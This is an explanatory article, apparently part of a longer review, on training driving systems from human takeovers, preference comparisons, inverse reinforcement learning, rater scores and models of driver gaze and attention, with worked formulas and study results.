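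The longest shifts seem to matter most. Success was 75.25% with only the half-second shift and 75.93% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds. Adding the shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.48%. Many corrections may have been roughly two seconds late, but each setting has only one figure, so luck may explain part of the sudden jump.

A reconstructed scene also can't show how other people would respond to the new behaviour, because the surrounding traffic follows its recorded path whatever the car does. If the car brakes early, the driver behind doesn't react, and an oncoming driver never slows down to let it through. The car succeeds if it passes automated checks, mainly for collisions with other road users, obstacles and kerbs. They do little to test whether it took the right turning, even though navigation was the most common reason for takeovers. Only a road trial could show whether the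 policy now overreacts on the uneventful roads where it spends most of its time, because every test scene comes from a takeover.

### Carrying a correction forward

Ren and colleagues apply a correction to earlier moments, while Cai and colleagues apply it to later ones. Their method, predictive preference learning, uses a simple model of the car's motion to predict the next second of driving if the car keeps doing what it is doing. The screen shows the prediction as a row of dots, and the person takes over if the dots run into another car.

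The takeover provides one situation, an action that the person rejected and an action that the person chose. The computer attaches the same pair of actions to the first L predicted situations, and for each one it calculates:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln π(a⁺) − ln π(a⁻)])

Here π(a⁺) and π(a⁻) are the probabilities that the policy gives to the chosen and the rejected action, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy also learns by directly copying what the person did.

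The person never acted in those later situations, so the labels are guesses. A gentle turn that clears a cone 15 metres away may not be enough at 10 metres. A larger L lets the policy learn about more dangerous situations, but more of the labels are wrong. In the driving simulator, L = 4, less than half a second ahead, worked best.

With a human teacher, the policy succeeded in 76% of test runs after 10,000 steps of training, of which the person drove about 2,900. Proxy value propagation succeeded in 46%, with the person driving about 4,900 steps. The session took 12 minutes. Cai and colleagues tested only in simulators, and they assume that the person always knows the best action and performs it accurately, which is fair for an attentive teacher with a game controller but a poor assumption about a commuter.

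### Warnings before the takeover

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, use language to learn from the moments before a takeover. Their method, TakeVLA, retrains a vision-language-action model, which takes in a camera image, writes a short statement of what to do and why, and then plans a path based on that statement. Nobody has demonstrated a better action for the second before a takeover, so the model has no action to copy. Afterwards, the software can use its record of what triggered the takeover to write the statement that would have been right a second earlier. For example, it might replace an instruction to decelerate and stay behind another vehicle with "Stop now to avoid a collision". For that second, training corrects only the words and relies on the link the model has already learned between words and actions.

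In a further stage, the computer replays the scenes around takeovers and has the model try several responses to each. It rewards those that avoid collisions and stay close to the expert's path.

Gao and colleagues tested the result on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. After three rounds of training, the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, rose from 84.79 to 89.72. The success rate, which is the share of routes that the car completed in time and without a violation, rose from 64.84% to 73.73%, and average time-to-collision increased by 11.76%. In a comparison after one round, adding the warnings raised average time-to-collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds but barely changed the success rate (68.04% to 68.35%).

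The "expert" that took over was PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the exact state of the traffic from the simulator. It stepped in when the policy failed to slow down within half a second of the program's decision to do so, when a collision was less than a second away at current speeds, or when the car was stuck in dense traffic. Because a known rule triggered each takeover, these takeovers have none of the ambiguity of human ones, and the software could write such precise warnings.

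Tesla now requires drivers to give a reason when they take over from Full Self-Driving, its Level 2 system. A prompt stays on the screen until the driver picks Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical, or records a voice note. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* (2026), some drivers tap a random option to clear the prompt, and drivers can also send an empty voice note with a double tap. The prompt also appears just when the driver may need to concentrate on the road. The categories don't cover every reason for taking over, either. Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026) gives a first-hand example of taking over simply to back into a parking space and usually choosing "Preference", which wrongly registers as a complaint about the driving.

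Tesla also pays hundreds of workers in a Utah office to label good and bad driving in the footage, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*. Two former employees recalled drivers taking over at the last second when the software failed to recognise pedestrians on a crossing. A person watching such a clip can tell that the takeover was both necessary and late, but someone has to watch every clip.

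### Cars that adapt to their drivers

Takeovers that reflect taste are useless for fixing errors, but they can help a car suit its driver. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, built a version of the Porsche speed system that changes its speed on the next trip wherever the driver intervened. People react late, so when the driver presses the pedal, the software extends the intervention backwards along the road by half its length, up to three seconds. People also overdo their corrections, so it averages the driver's speed with its own, then smooths the result. If the system takes a bend at 60 kilometres an hour and the driver speeds up to 80, the next trip's speed will be about 70. Changes to the set speed carry over in full.

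Forty-three regular users of driver assistance tried an ordinary system and an adaptive one on a simulated country road. They spent 54.68% of the time intervening with the ordinary system and 22.97% with the adaptive one. Their average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everybody used the ordinary system first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The adaptive system also learned from unintentional inputs, which drivers found irritating to undo. Several drivers preferred the adaptive system's speeds but gave it a lower overall rating because the car sometimes drove above or below the displayed speed without explanation.

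The study did not measure safety, and there is good reason to think that a system can satisfy drivers more while being less safe. On the real commutes in 2024, the most common preference was for a different speed on a straight road. In about 85% of those cases, the driver wanted to go faster than the legal limit. An adaptive system would learn to exceed the limit in those cases. Its driver would be more satisfied and take over less, but a crash at the higher speed would do more harm.

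The commuters' satisfaction ratings also support this. Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied, but the link was clear only for situations the system was supposed to handle. Having to brake for red lights and give-way junctions had no significant effect on satisfaction. A study of seventeen drivers is too small to rule out an effect, but Schwager and colleagues suggest that people are lenient about things the system was never meant to do. A missed red light is far more dangerous than a sluggish exit from a roundabout, so a company that tuned its cars for satisfaction might neglect the takeovers that matter most for safety. It would be safer to let drivers' habits adjust settings such as how gently the car brakes, but not its speed limits or minimum gaps.

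### Mistakes that nobody corrected

A driver can only correct a mistake after noticing it. Expert Intervention Learning, an earlier method that Schwager and colleagues drew on, assumes that the policy did well wherever the person didn't step in, and training reinforces what it did there. Ren and colleagues' scorer makes a similar assumption, because it uses automated driving more than six seconds before a takeover as an example of what to do. The assumption is reasonable when a teacher is watching closely, but a car's owner may be looking at a phone.

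Suppose a policy makes 100 dangerous mistakes at busy junctions and 100 on quiet motorways, and drivers correct 90 at the junctions and 50 on the motorways. The takeover logs will contain only those corrections, so motorways will look like the smaller problem. Most of the 50 motorway mistakes that drivers missed will have ended without a crash, because nothing was in the way, and they can enter the training data as approved driving. If drivers relax as the policy improves, they will catch a smaller share of its mistakes, and the fall in takeovers will look like progress. A test built from takeover logs won't reveal this, because it also leaves out the mistakes that drivers missed.

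Wang and Zhou's measure might help find some of them. They fitted a formula to the way drivers brake after taking over, then applied it to the approach before the takeover to estimate how quickly a human driver would have been closing on the vehicle ahead. The more the assisted car's closing speed exceeded that estimate, the more likely a takeover was. The same calculation could flag approaches where most people would have braked but this driver did nothing. The signal is weak so far, since adding it to a model that already included speed and closing rate improved the prediction of takeovers only from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

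Crashes are easier to find than mistakes that end harmlessly. The clips that the Tesla workers described to Reuters included cars hitting animals, sometimes without braking first. Harmless mistakes are far more common, and in those cases a company would need to know whether the driver was watching the road before it could count the lack of a takeover as approval.

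## Learning from ratings, comparisons and inferred goals

Engineers can estimate what people value, write it down as a reward function and have a computer search for driving that scores well, instead of training a policy to copy what drivers do. A good reward function can accurately score manoeuvres that nobody has demonstrated. But if the function overrates some bad manoeuvres, the search will tend to find them.

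### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Engineers first choose some features of a trajectory (the path a vehicle takes over time), such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the computer has to find the weights:

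R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Many sets of weights explain the same behaviour. If every weight is zero, all routes are equally good, so whatever the driver did was optimal. Doubling all the weights doesn't change which route is best. If the motorway is both the faster way to work and the one with fewer turns, no number of trips to work will show whether the driver cares about time or turns.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with part of this by giving every trajectory a probability:

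P(trajectory) = exp(R) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the trajectories considered, so the probabilities add up to 1. Two routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route with a reward one point lower is about 2.7 times less likely. Drivers can therefore make a poor choice occasionally without contradicting the model. To fit the weights, the computer compares the model's routes with the real ones. If real drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the computer raises the weight on motorways. It keeps adjusting the weights until the averages match. The result is the most spread-out probability distribution (the one with maximum entropy) that matches those averages, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed to fit the data. All-zero weights now fit only if drivers choose at random. The method still can't separate the effects of features that always occur together.

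Ziebart and colleagues trained a model to predict drivers' routes, using GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. The model learned from a fifth of the usable trips and then predicted the route for the other 7,403, given the start and the destination. On average, its most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.38% for a simple estimate of the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 52.98% of trips, while the fastest-route estimate did so on 43.12%.

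Z is much easier to calculate for route choice than for steering and braking, because a computer can list the sensible routes but not the sensible ways to steer and brake.

### People who want a calmer car

Inverse reinforcement learning can recover what a driver was aiming for, but passengers may want something else. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator and return later as passengers. The simulated car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own, though they weren't told that one was theirs. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and the preferred styles were more defensive on average.

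Most participants thought they were choosing their own driving style. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they believed was theirs, but the style they believed was theirs had a correlation of only 0.40 with their real one. The preference for caution also depended on the situation, and was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. The simulator didn't move, so participants could not feel the braking or the bends.

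In a survey described in Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, most respondents likewise wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. The Porsche commuters who kept pushing their cars above the speed limit were still steering, so their behaviour may not contradict this. Basu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. If that is right, a car that learns from its owner's driving will be too aggressive for the same owner as a passenger, and more recordings of that owner's driving won't correct the problem.

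### Asking which of two is better

One reply is to show people driving they have never done and ask what they think of it. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, showed people two trajectories at a time and asked which was better. People find this easier than demonstrating an aggressive manoeuvre or giving it a number. The usual formula for the answer is:

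P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two trajectories to choose from, so Z is easy to calculate. If the rewards are equal, people choose each trajectory half the time. If A's reward is two points higher, they choose A about 88% of the time.

As an invented example, suppose a passenger cares about the gap to the car ahead, in seconds, and the travel time, in minutes. The computer starts with three equally likely guesses about the passenger's reward:

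| Guess | Reward | Chance of choosing A | Probability after the answer "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 × gap − 0.5 × time | 88% | 59% |
| Balanced | 2 × gap − 1 × time | 50% | 33% |
| Hurried | 1 × gap − 1.5 × time | 12% | 8% |

Trajectory A keeps a gap of three seconds and takes 22 minutes, while trajectory B keeps a gap of two seconds and takes 20. Under the cautious guess, A gains 3 points for the extra second of gap and loses 1 point for the extra two minutes, so it scores 2 points higher than B. The passenger chooses A. The computer then multiplies each guess's probability by the chance that the passenger would choose A if that guess were right, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

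How much the system learns depends on the question. If A had the longer gap and were also two minutes faster, it would be four points better under all three guesses. The passenger would almost certainly choose it, and the probabilities would not change. In a better second question, the option with the extra second of gap would take four minutes longer. If the passenger still chooses it, the probability of the cautious guess rises to 91%. If not, the balanced guess becomes the most likely, at 55%.

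Sadigh and colleagues did this with a continuous range of weights instead of three guesses. Each answer makes some weights implausible, and the software generates the pair of trajectories whose comparison should eliminate the largest share of the remaining weights. In simulated driving, this method found the right reward faster than unplanned questions or questions drawn from a ready-made set of trajectories.

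A choice between two options carries little information, so researchers have tried asking people for more. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) lets people use a slider to show how much better one option is. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about the features behind a choice. In a laboratory study of driving style, the rewards it learned were significantly closer to what participants wanted.

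No question can reveal a preference about something the reward function's features leave out, such as how close the car passes to cyclists. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to learn an extra feature from the comparisons. The learned feature improved predictions of people's choices and differed from person to person.

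### Rating a drone while it learns

People can also rate a vehicle as it acts, which researchers call evaluative feedback. Someone who can't fly a drone can still recognize a bad landing. But a bad rating doesn't show the drone what to do instead, and a drone that starts with random commands would get many bad ratings and break some propellers before it earned a good one.

*Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (2018) proposed that a person first demonstrate the task, then let the policy fly and intervene when needed, and start rating it only when it is good enough to be worth rating. The ratings refine a reward model already begun from the demonstrations and interventions, and reinforcement learning then uses that model to improve the policy.

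The first drone experiment covered only the early stages. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) trained a simulated quadrotor to land on a pad after 4, 8, 12 or 20 human interactions, and tested each policy in 100 landing attempts. The combined method used 37.79% fewer human samples than demonstrations alone and completed 1.90 times as many landings per sample. These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because a pilot who is waiting to intervene produces no samples but still has to watch.

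The follow-up dissertation, *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), added reinforcement learning. The combination beat both plain copying and reinforcement learning alone, even though rewards were sparse. In a separate case study, a drone learned to land through inverse reinforcement learning and outperformed the human average after 100 rounds. The dissertation recommends using human input at every stage of learning, not only to define the reward. That seems sensible given how much of the early gain came from demonstrations and interventions.

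### How Waymo's raters score a path

People now rate cars' driving at a desk. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) published 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling over in front of the car. Raters first watch the whole recording and mark the moment when a driving decision is needed. A prediction model then generates up to 64 five-second paths, and software cuts these down to about a dozen varied ones. The raters choose three, at least one of which must be good.

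Raters see the camera images, a map, the other road users and the candidate paths, and can move back and forth in time. Every path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Deductions add up, and raters can deduct more when a path has several faults at once. A path needs 6 points to count as safe and feasible. Taken literally, this is lenient, because a path whose only fault is a near miss could keep 8 points, the same as one that brakes needlessly and then hesitates.

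To test a driving model, the computer compares the model's path with the three rated ones after three seconds and again after five. Around each rated path is a zone within which the model receives that path's full score. At 11 metres a second or more, the zone after three seconds extends 1 metre to either side and 4 metres forwards and back. After five seconds it extends 1.8 and 7.2 metres. At lower speeds it shrinks, to no less than half that size. Outside the zone, the score falls quickly:

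score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the model's error divided by the size of the zone, calculated both sideways and lengthwise, using whichever result is larger. To get the rater feedback score, the computer takes the best score from the three rated paths, averages the scores for the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4.

Suppose the best path has a rating of 10, the other two are far away and the model's path is always 1.5 metres to the side of the best one. After three seconds d is 1.5, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. After five seconds the model's path is inside the zone and scores 10. The average is 6.6.

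The older measure is the average distance between the model's path and the path the car actually took. It penalises a model for passing an obstacle on the left if the recorded car passed on the right, even if both routes were safe. Across 19 models that research teams submitted to Waymo, the two measures agreed only loosely. One model's paths were among the closest to the recorded ones, but its rater feedback score was lower than most.

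### Training on the preferences

The same judgements can train a model as well as test it. Among the models that Xu, Lin and colleagues describe in detail, Poutine had the highest rater feedback score, 7.986, and it was trained by reinforcement learning with that score as its reward. AutoVLA, which used distance to the recorded path as its reward, scored 7.556. Xu, Lin and colleagues credit the choice of reward for much of the difference, but the two models also learned from different data.

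Many newer methods skip the reward function and train directly on pairs of paths. In direct preference optimisation, the formula for comparisons stays the same, but the policy's own probabilities replace the reward:

R = β × ln(π / π_ref)

π is the probability that the policy now gives to a path, π_ref is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a constant. Training increases the ratio π/π_ref for the preferred path relative to the rejected one. *CoReVLA* (2025) takes its pairs from human takeovers. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains on individual paths rather than pairs.

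In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) asked whether the pairs need to come from a person. They gave camera images and a drawing of 12 possible paths to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, and asked it to reason about the scene and choose one path. Comparing the chosen path with each of the others gave 11 pairs, while human ratings of three paths give only three.

| Training | Rater feedback score | Average distance error |
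|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| AI-made pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Copying the top-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Copying, then human pairs as well | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Copying, then AI-made pairs as well | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

The largest single gain came from copying the path that human raters liked best. The AI-made pairs raised the score more than the human ones did, but the human ones brought the car closer to the top-rated path. The number of pairs probably explains the AI-made pairs' larger gain better than any advantage Gemini has over people in judging driving, since the paths Gemini chose scored 7.30, hardly better than the 7.23 for the paths to which the original model gave the highest probability. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues also point to the number of pairs, along with noise in the human ratings.

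Preference training can also give a car a driving style. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained a model from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto to drive more aggressively, for instance by overtaking a cyclist instead of following. They rewarded the model for staying close to recordings of aggressive human driving. Five annotators then compared paths from the old and new models in 199 scenes without knowing which was which. They judged the new model at least as good at the requested style in about 75% of cases, against 65% for a model trained only to copy the same recordings. The 75% includes ties, and the researchers had picked scenes where the old model was far from the requested style. The annotators were also judging whether the driving was aggressive, not whether a car should drive that way.

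### What a rater at a desk misses

Someone who rates driving without riding in the car doesn't feel the braking or the fear of a lorry alongside. This can help, because a rater isn't in a hurry to get to work and so is less likely than a commuter to forgive speeding. But for judging comfort, there is no good substitute for putting people in the seat, as Basu and colleagues did in their simulator.

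Hindsight may be the more serious problem, because Waymo's raters can check each path against what the other road users went on to do. A path that passes close to a child on the kerb looks fine if the child stayed there, but the car could not have known it would. The criteria cover near misses and late reactions, so a careful rater can still deduct points. A stricter procedure would have some raters score the paths before they see what happened next.

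Raters also disagree. Li, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that annotations can be subjective and inconsistent, and they averaged their five annotators' judgements. Xu, Lin and colleagues do not report how often two raters agree, so a difference of 0.15 points between two models is hard to interpret.

Averaging works when raters disagree because of slips, but badly when they want different things. If 75% of answers favour waiting behind a cyclist over passing, the comparison formula gives a reward difference of about 1.1 points, whether every rater wavers or a quarter of them firmly prefer to pass. Learning a separate reward for each person, as Katz and colleagues did, solves this for matters of taste. It does not resolve disagreements about safety, because the cyclist has no say in the passenger's settings. Waymo's method of accepting several good paths is more suitable there, and *Reasoning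 models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a German dataset of rare situations, also scores models against more than one manoeuvre.

### When the policy exploits the reward

The cautious passenger in the earlier example answered questions about gaps of two and three seconds, but the formula derived from those answers puts no upper limit on the value of a gap. A gap of 30 seconds instead of three adds 81 points, and each extra minute of travel subtracts half a point, so the car would travel up to 162 minutes longer to get it, which the passenger never asked for. An engineer would notice this error and cap the value of the gap, but the same kind of error is much harder to find in a neural network.

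Even small errors in a learned reward can make a car unsafe. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, simulated a car that predicted a nearby driver's behaviour from a learned estimate of that driver's reward, then searched for the most dangerous thing the driver could do if the estimate were slightly wrong. The car became unsafe at an error of 0.11 on the reward's scale in a lane change, but at only 0.025 at a junction. A person's answers to 100 comparison questions suggested allowing for an error of about 0.1, so the estimate was accurate enough for the lane change but not for the junction.

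The usual defence is to keep the new policy close to the old one. Direct preference optimisation does this through π_ref, and Li, Ren and colleagues added a penalty for forgetting the original model's behaviour. With a weak penalty, their model's paths became less varied, and its best path in each scene was further from the human one. A strong penalty prevents this, but it limits what the policy can learn and can't repair faults in the original policy.

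The rater feedback score also has gaps that a policy could exploit. At higher speeds, a path can be almost a metre closer to a cyclist after three seconds than the top-rated path and still get full marks. A model trained on this score therefore needs a different test, such as a count of simulated crashes. It also needs new ratings, because the raters judged only three paths per scene. If a retrained policy finds a fourth path that is far from all three, it gets 4 points no matter how good or dangerous that path is.

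## Modelling what a driver or pilot has seen

A driver who doesn't take over may approve of the car's driving or may not be watching. To tell which, a company needs to estimate what the driver has seen. The same estimate can help software determine when to warn the driver and how much help they need when taking over.

### Gaze, awareness and demand

A model of attention can estimate where a person is looking, what they have noticed, or what they need to know in the situation. Cameras can measure gaze, but researchers have to infer what the person has noticed. What a driver needs to know depends on the road layout, the traffic rules and where the driver is going.

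Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, describe a driver who is about to go straight on at a junction and looks right, where a cyclist is riding away along the main road. Software that records only gaze direction registers a glance away from the road ahead, which many systems count as distraction. Software that also identifies objects registers a look at the cyclist, who is irrelevant to the manoeuvre and happened to be there. Neither records the driver's purpose, which was probably to check for traffic from the right.

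A driver may look at a cyclist without noticing them. Researchers call this "looked but failed to see", and it can lead a driver to pull out in front of an approaching motorcycle they have just looked straight at. People also notice things without looking at them. When a driver checks over one shoulder, their gaze may land on the guardrail while they see the empty lane out of the corner of their eye, and the eye tracker records only the glance at the guardrail.

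Ahlström and colleagues define demand using a theory called minimum required attention. For each manoeuvre, an analyst marks the areas the driver must check and the stretch of road on which they must check them. Drivers who check every area in time count as attentive, even if they spend the remaining time looking at a billboard. An empty side road matters as much as a busy one, because the driver needs to know that nothing is coming. Analysts have to mark these requirements by hand, and the theory doesn't specify how long a look has to be.

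Experiments have tested how much drivers need to see the road by letting them black out their own view with a switch. Drivers did this least when they were approaching a junction or closing on an oncoming vehicle. In a simulator where the view went dark and stayed dark, the average time before drivers crashed or left the road was at least twice as long as drivers typically chose to go without seeing. Drivers therefore have some attention to spare, and a glance away from the road isn't necessarily a lapse.

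### The SEEV model

SEEV, which stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, predicts how people divide their gaze among several places. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into software that simulates pilots at work. The formula gives the chance that a person will look at an area:

P(area) = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

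The capital letters describe the area and the small letters are weights:

- Salience (S) is how strongly an event there attracts the eye. Gore and colleagues give 1 to a change without added brightness and 4 to repeated flashing. An area where nothing is happening gets 0.
- Effort (EF) is the angle between the area and the place the person is looking at now, divided by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1.
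- Expectancy (EX) is how often the information there changes, from 0 for none to 1 for high.
- Value (V) is the importance of each task multiplied by the area's relevance to it, added up over all the tasks.

In this invented example, a driver is looking at the road and has two tasks, avoiding a collision (importance 0.8) and following the navigation (0.2). The road has a relevance of 1 to the first task and 0.33 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.87. The mirror is 45 degrees away and the screen is 27. The weight on salience is 0.25 and the other weights are 1. The scores don't add up to 1, so the last column shows each score divided by the total.

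| Area | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share of gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.87 | 74% |
| Mirror | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 4% |
| Screen | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 22% |

If a message flashes on the screen, the screen's salience rises to 4 and its score goes up by 1. Its share then rises to 44%, and the road's falls to 53%. This happens even if the message is trivial, because salience doesn't depend on importance.

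Leaving out salience and effort gives a rough estimate of where the driver would look if information were all that mattered. The mirror's share then rises from 4% to 18%, so in this example the driver neglects the mirror mainly because it is awkward to look at.

SEEV is useful to designers because it can predict gaze in a cockpit that nobody has built yet, whereas the older method in the same software needed a known scanning pattern. But an analyst has to choose most of the model's numbers, and different choices can change its predictions a lot. SEEV also predicts only where people look. *N-SEEV*, an extension by Steelman, McCarley and colleagues (2009), predicts how many eye movements a person makes before looking at a new signal, which is closer to predicting noticing.

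### The AttenD buffer

AttenD, which the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute developed with the carmaker Saab, turns a record of glances into a running estimate of attention. It gives the driver a two-second buffer, which drains in real time while the driver looks away from the region ahead. When the driver looks back, the buffer holds steady for 0.1 seconds and then refills at the same rate. If the buffer reaches zero, AttenD classifies the driver as distracted. A look at a mirror or the speedometer does not drain the buffer for the first second.

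Suppose a driver with a full two-second buffer looks at a phone for 1.5 seconds, which leaves 0.5 seconds in the buffer. The driver then looks at the road for 0.6 seconds. The first 0.1 seconds add nothing, and the other 0.5 bring the buffer to 1.0. The next glance at the phone lasts 1.2 seconds and empties the buffer after one second. AttenD therefore detects distraction that a rule flagging only single glances longer than two seconds would have missed.

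AttenD's buffer refills fully in 2.1 seconds, which is probably too fast. People need about 0.2 seconds to perceive the basics of a road scene and 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to understand it, but anticipating what comes next takes four to eight seconds, according to preliminary estimates. In a simulator experiment, the road disappeared for two seconds at a time while drivers looked down at a device. Five of the 11 drivers who saw the road for two seconds between these gaps hit the vehicle in front when it braked, compared with one of the ten who saw it for six seconds. AttenD would treat two seconds and six seconds of looking at the road as almost equally good.

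The original AttenD also doesn't account for traffic or speed, so it treats two seconds on a phone the same in a queue as at 120 kilometres an hour, when the car travels 67 metres in that time. *Exploratory Development of Algorithms for Determining Driver Attention Status* compared four buffer-based methods using video of 24 drivers, and the best one combined glance location with speed. Safe-D's *Improving Methods to Measure Attentiveness Through Driver Monitoring* likewise recommends using at least those two measures, because glance location alone isn't enough to determine whether a driver is attentive.

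A later version of AttenD has separate buffers for the road and each mirror, which drain faster when the driver exceeds the speed limit. Its developers tested it in a simulator with 16 professional bus drivers, who sometimes had to use a ticketing touch screen while driving. It flagged distraction in 12.5% of the ticketing tasks and 2.2% of comparable driving without ticketing. A cruder rule, which counted any look of more than two seconds away from a small area straight ahead, flagged 95.3% and 50.9%. The cruder rule is useless as a warning because it goes off during half of ordinary driving. It is harder to say whether 12.5% is the right figure, because the comparison had no independent measure of when the drivers were distracted.

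Even a rough buffer could improve the training data from takeovers, because when a driver's buffer was empty, a company could stop treating the automated driving as approved.

### Predicting gaze from video

A camera facing the driver measures where that driver is looking. A gaze-prediction network takes in video of the road and predicts where a driver would look. Two datasets shaped the early work. DR(eye)VE recorded the gaze of people driving on real roads. Most of that driving is uneventful, so BDD-A used clips with sudden braking, which people watched in a laboratory. This gives more examples of people looking at hazards, but the viewers weren't steering, so their gaze may differ from a driver's.

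The model is trained to predict an attention map, which gives every pixel a share of the person's attention. *Visual attention prediction improves performance of autonomous drone racing agents* (Pfeiffer, Wengeler and colleagues, 2022) uses the DR(eye)VE procedure to make these maps for drone pilots. For each frame, the computer takes the gaze points from 25 neighbouring frames, about 0.4 seconds of flight, and centres a bell-shaped spot on each point. It keeps the highest value at each pixel and rescales the map so that its values add up to 1.

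The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ A × ln(A / P)

A is the real share of attention at a pixel, P is the predicted share, and the sum runs over all pixels. D is zero for a perfect prediction and infinite if the network predicts zero attention at a pixel where the person looked. Researchers also report the correlation between the two maps, which is 1 if they match perfectly.

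Both measures can give a poor model a good score, because drivers look at the centre of the road most of the time. Suppose a driver looks at the road in 90 frames out of 100 and at a pedestrian in the other ten. A model that predicts 90% road and 10% pedestrian in every frame, regardless of the video, has a loss of ln(1/0.9) = 0.11 in the road frames and ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 in the pedestrian frames. Its average loss is only 0.33, even though it is no help in the ten frames where a prediction would be useful.

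Pfeiffer and colleagues compared their network with the average map from the training data, which is the same for every image. The average map had a correlation of 0.281 with the pilots' real gaze, and the network had 0.487. The average map thus achieved more than half of the network's correlation without using the image. An existing network did slightly better, at 0.500, but was slower.

Gaze also depends on what the driver intends to do, which a video of the road doesn't fully show. A driver turning right at a junction needs to check different places from one going straight on. SCOUT, a model that uses the driver's actions and the context, improved on earlier models by over 80% overall but by only 30% in the most challenging scenarios. SCOUT+ gets comparable results using the kind of route and map that cars already have for navigation.

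Newer work tries to name the objects a driver attends to and explain why, as well as mapping attention. *Where, What, Why* (2025) aims for predictions that explain a driver's attention, and *From Scene to Object* (2026) uses text to guide its predictions. Other researchers start from the real driver's gaze and match it to the scene outside. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) estimates the exact point a driver is looking at, while *TransGaze-Object* (Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty, 2026) and *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) identify the object. Early systems only sorted gaze into a few zones inside the car, such as the mirror or the windscreen. Knowing the object is much more useful for judging awareness, because a driver looking through the windscreen could be looking at a pedestrian or at the sky.

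### From gaze to awareness

The simplest way to estimate awareness is to list the objects that matter and check which of them the driver has looked at. Suppose a driver approaching a junction needs to be aware of a pedestrian at the kerb and a car from the left, each with an importance of 3, and a cyclist behind and a traffic light, each with an importance of 2. The driver has looked at the light and the other car, so their awareness score is (2 + 3) / 10, or 50%, and the software can point out the pedestrian and the cyclist. A more careful version would count only looks above a minimum length and reduce their contribution to the score over time, because a pedestrian seen at the kerb may have since stepped into the road.

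*Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) goes further and models what an inattentive driver believes about the traffic. A driver might be following another car at the same speed, 30 metres behind, and look away just as that car begins to brake at 4 metres per second squared. If the driver assumes that nothing has changed, after two seconds they still believe the gap is 30 metres, when it is actually 30 − ½ × 4 × 2² = 22 metres and shrinking by 8 metres every second. The software warns the driver when their belief about how the car ahead is moving differs too much from its likely movement. If the car ahead had kept its speed, the driver's belief would have been correct and a warning unnecessary, but AttenD would have treated the two cases alike.

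Researchers can test such estimates with a freeze-probe test, in which they stop a simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask people what they know. The best-known version is the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The questions can cover perception (where was the nearest car behind you?), understanding (was it gaining on you?) and anticipation (would it have had to brake if you had changed lanes?). The researchers then compare the answers with the estimate for each object.

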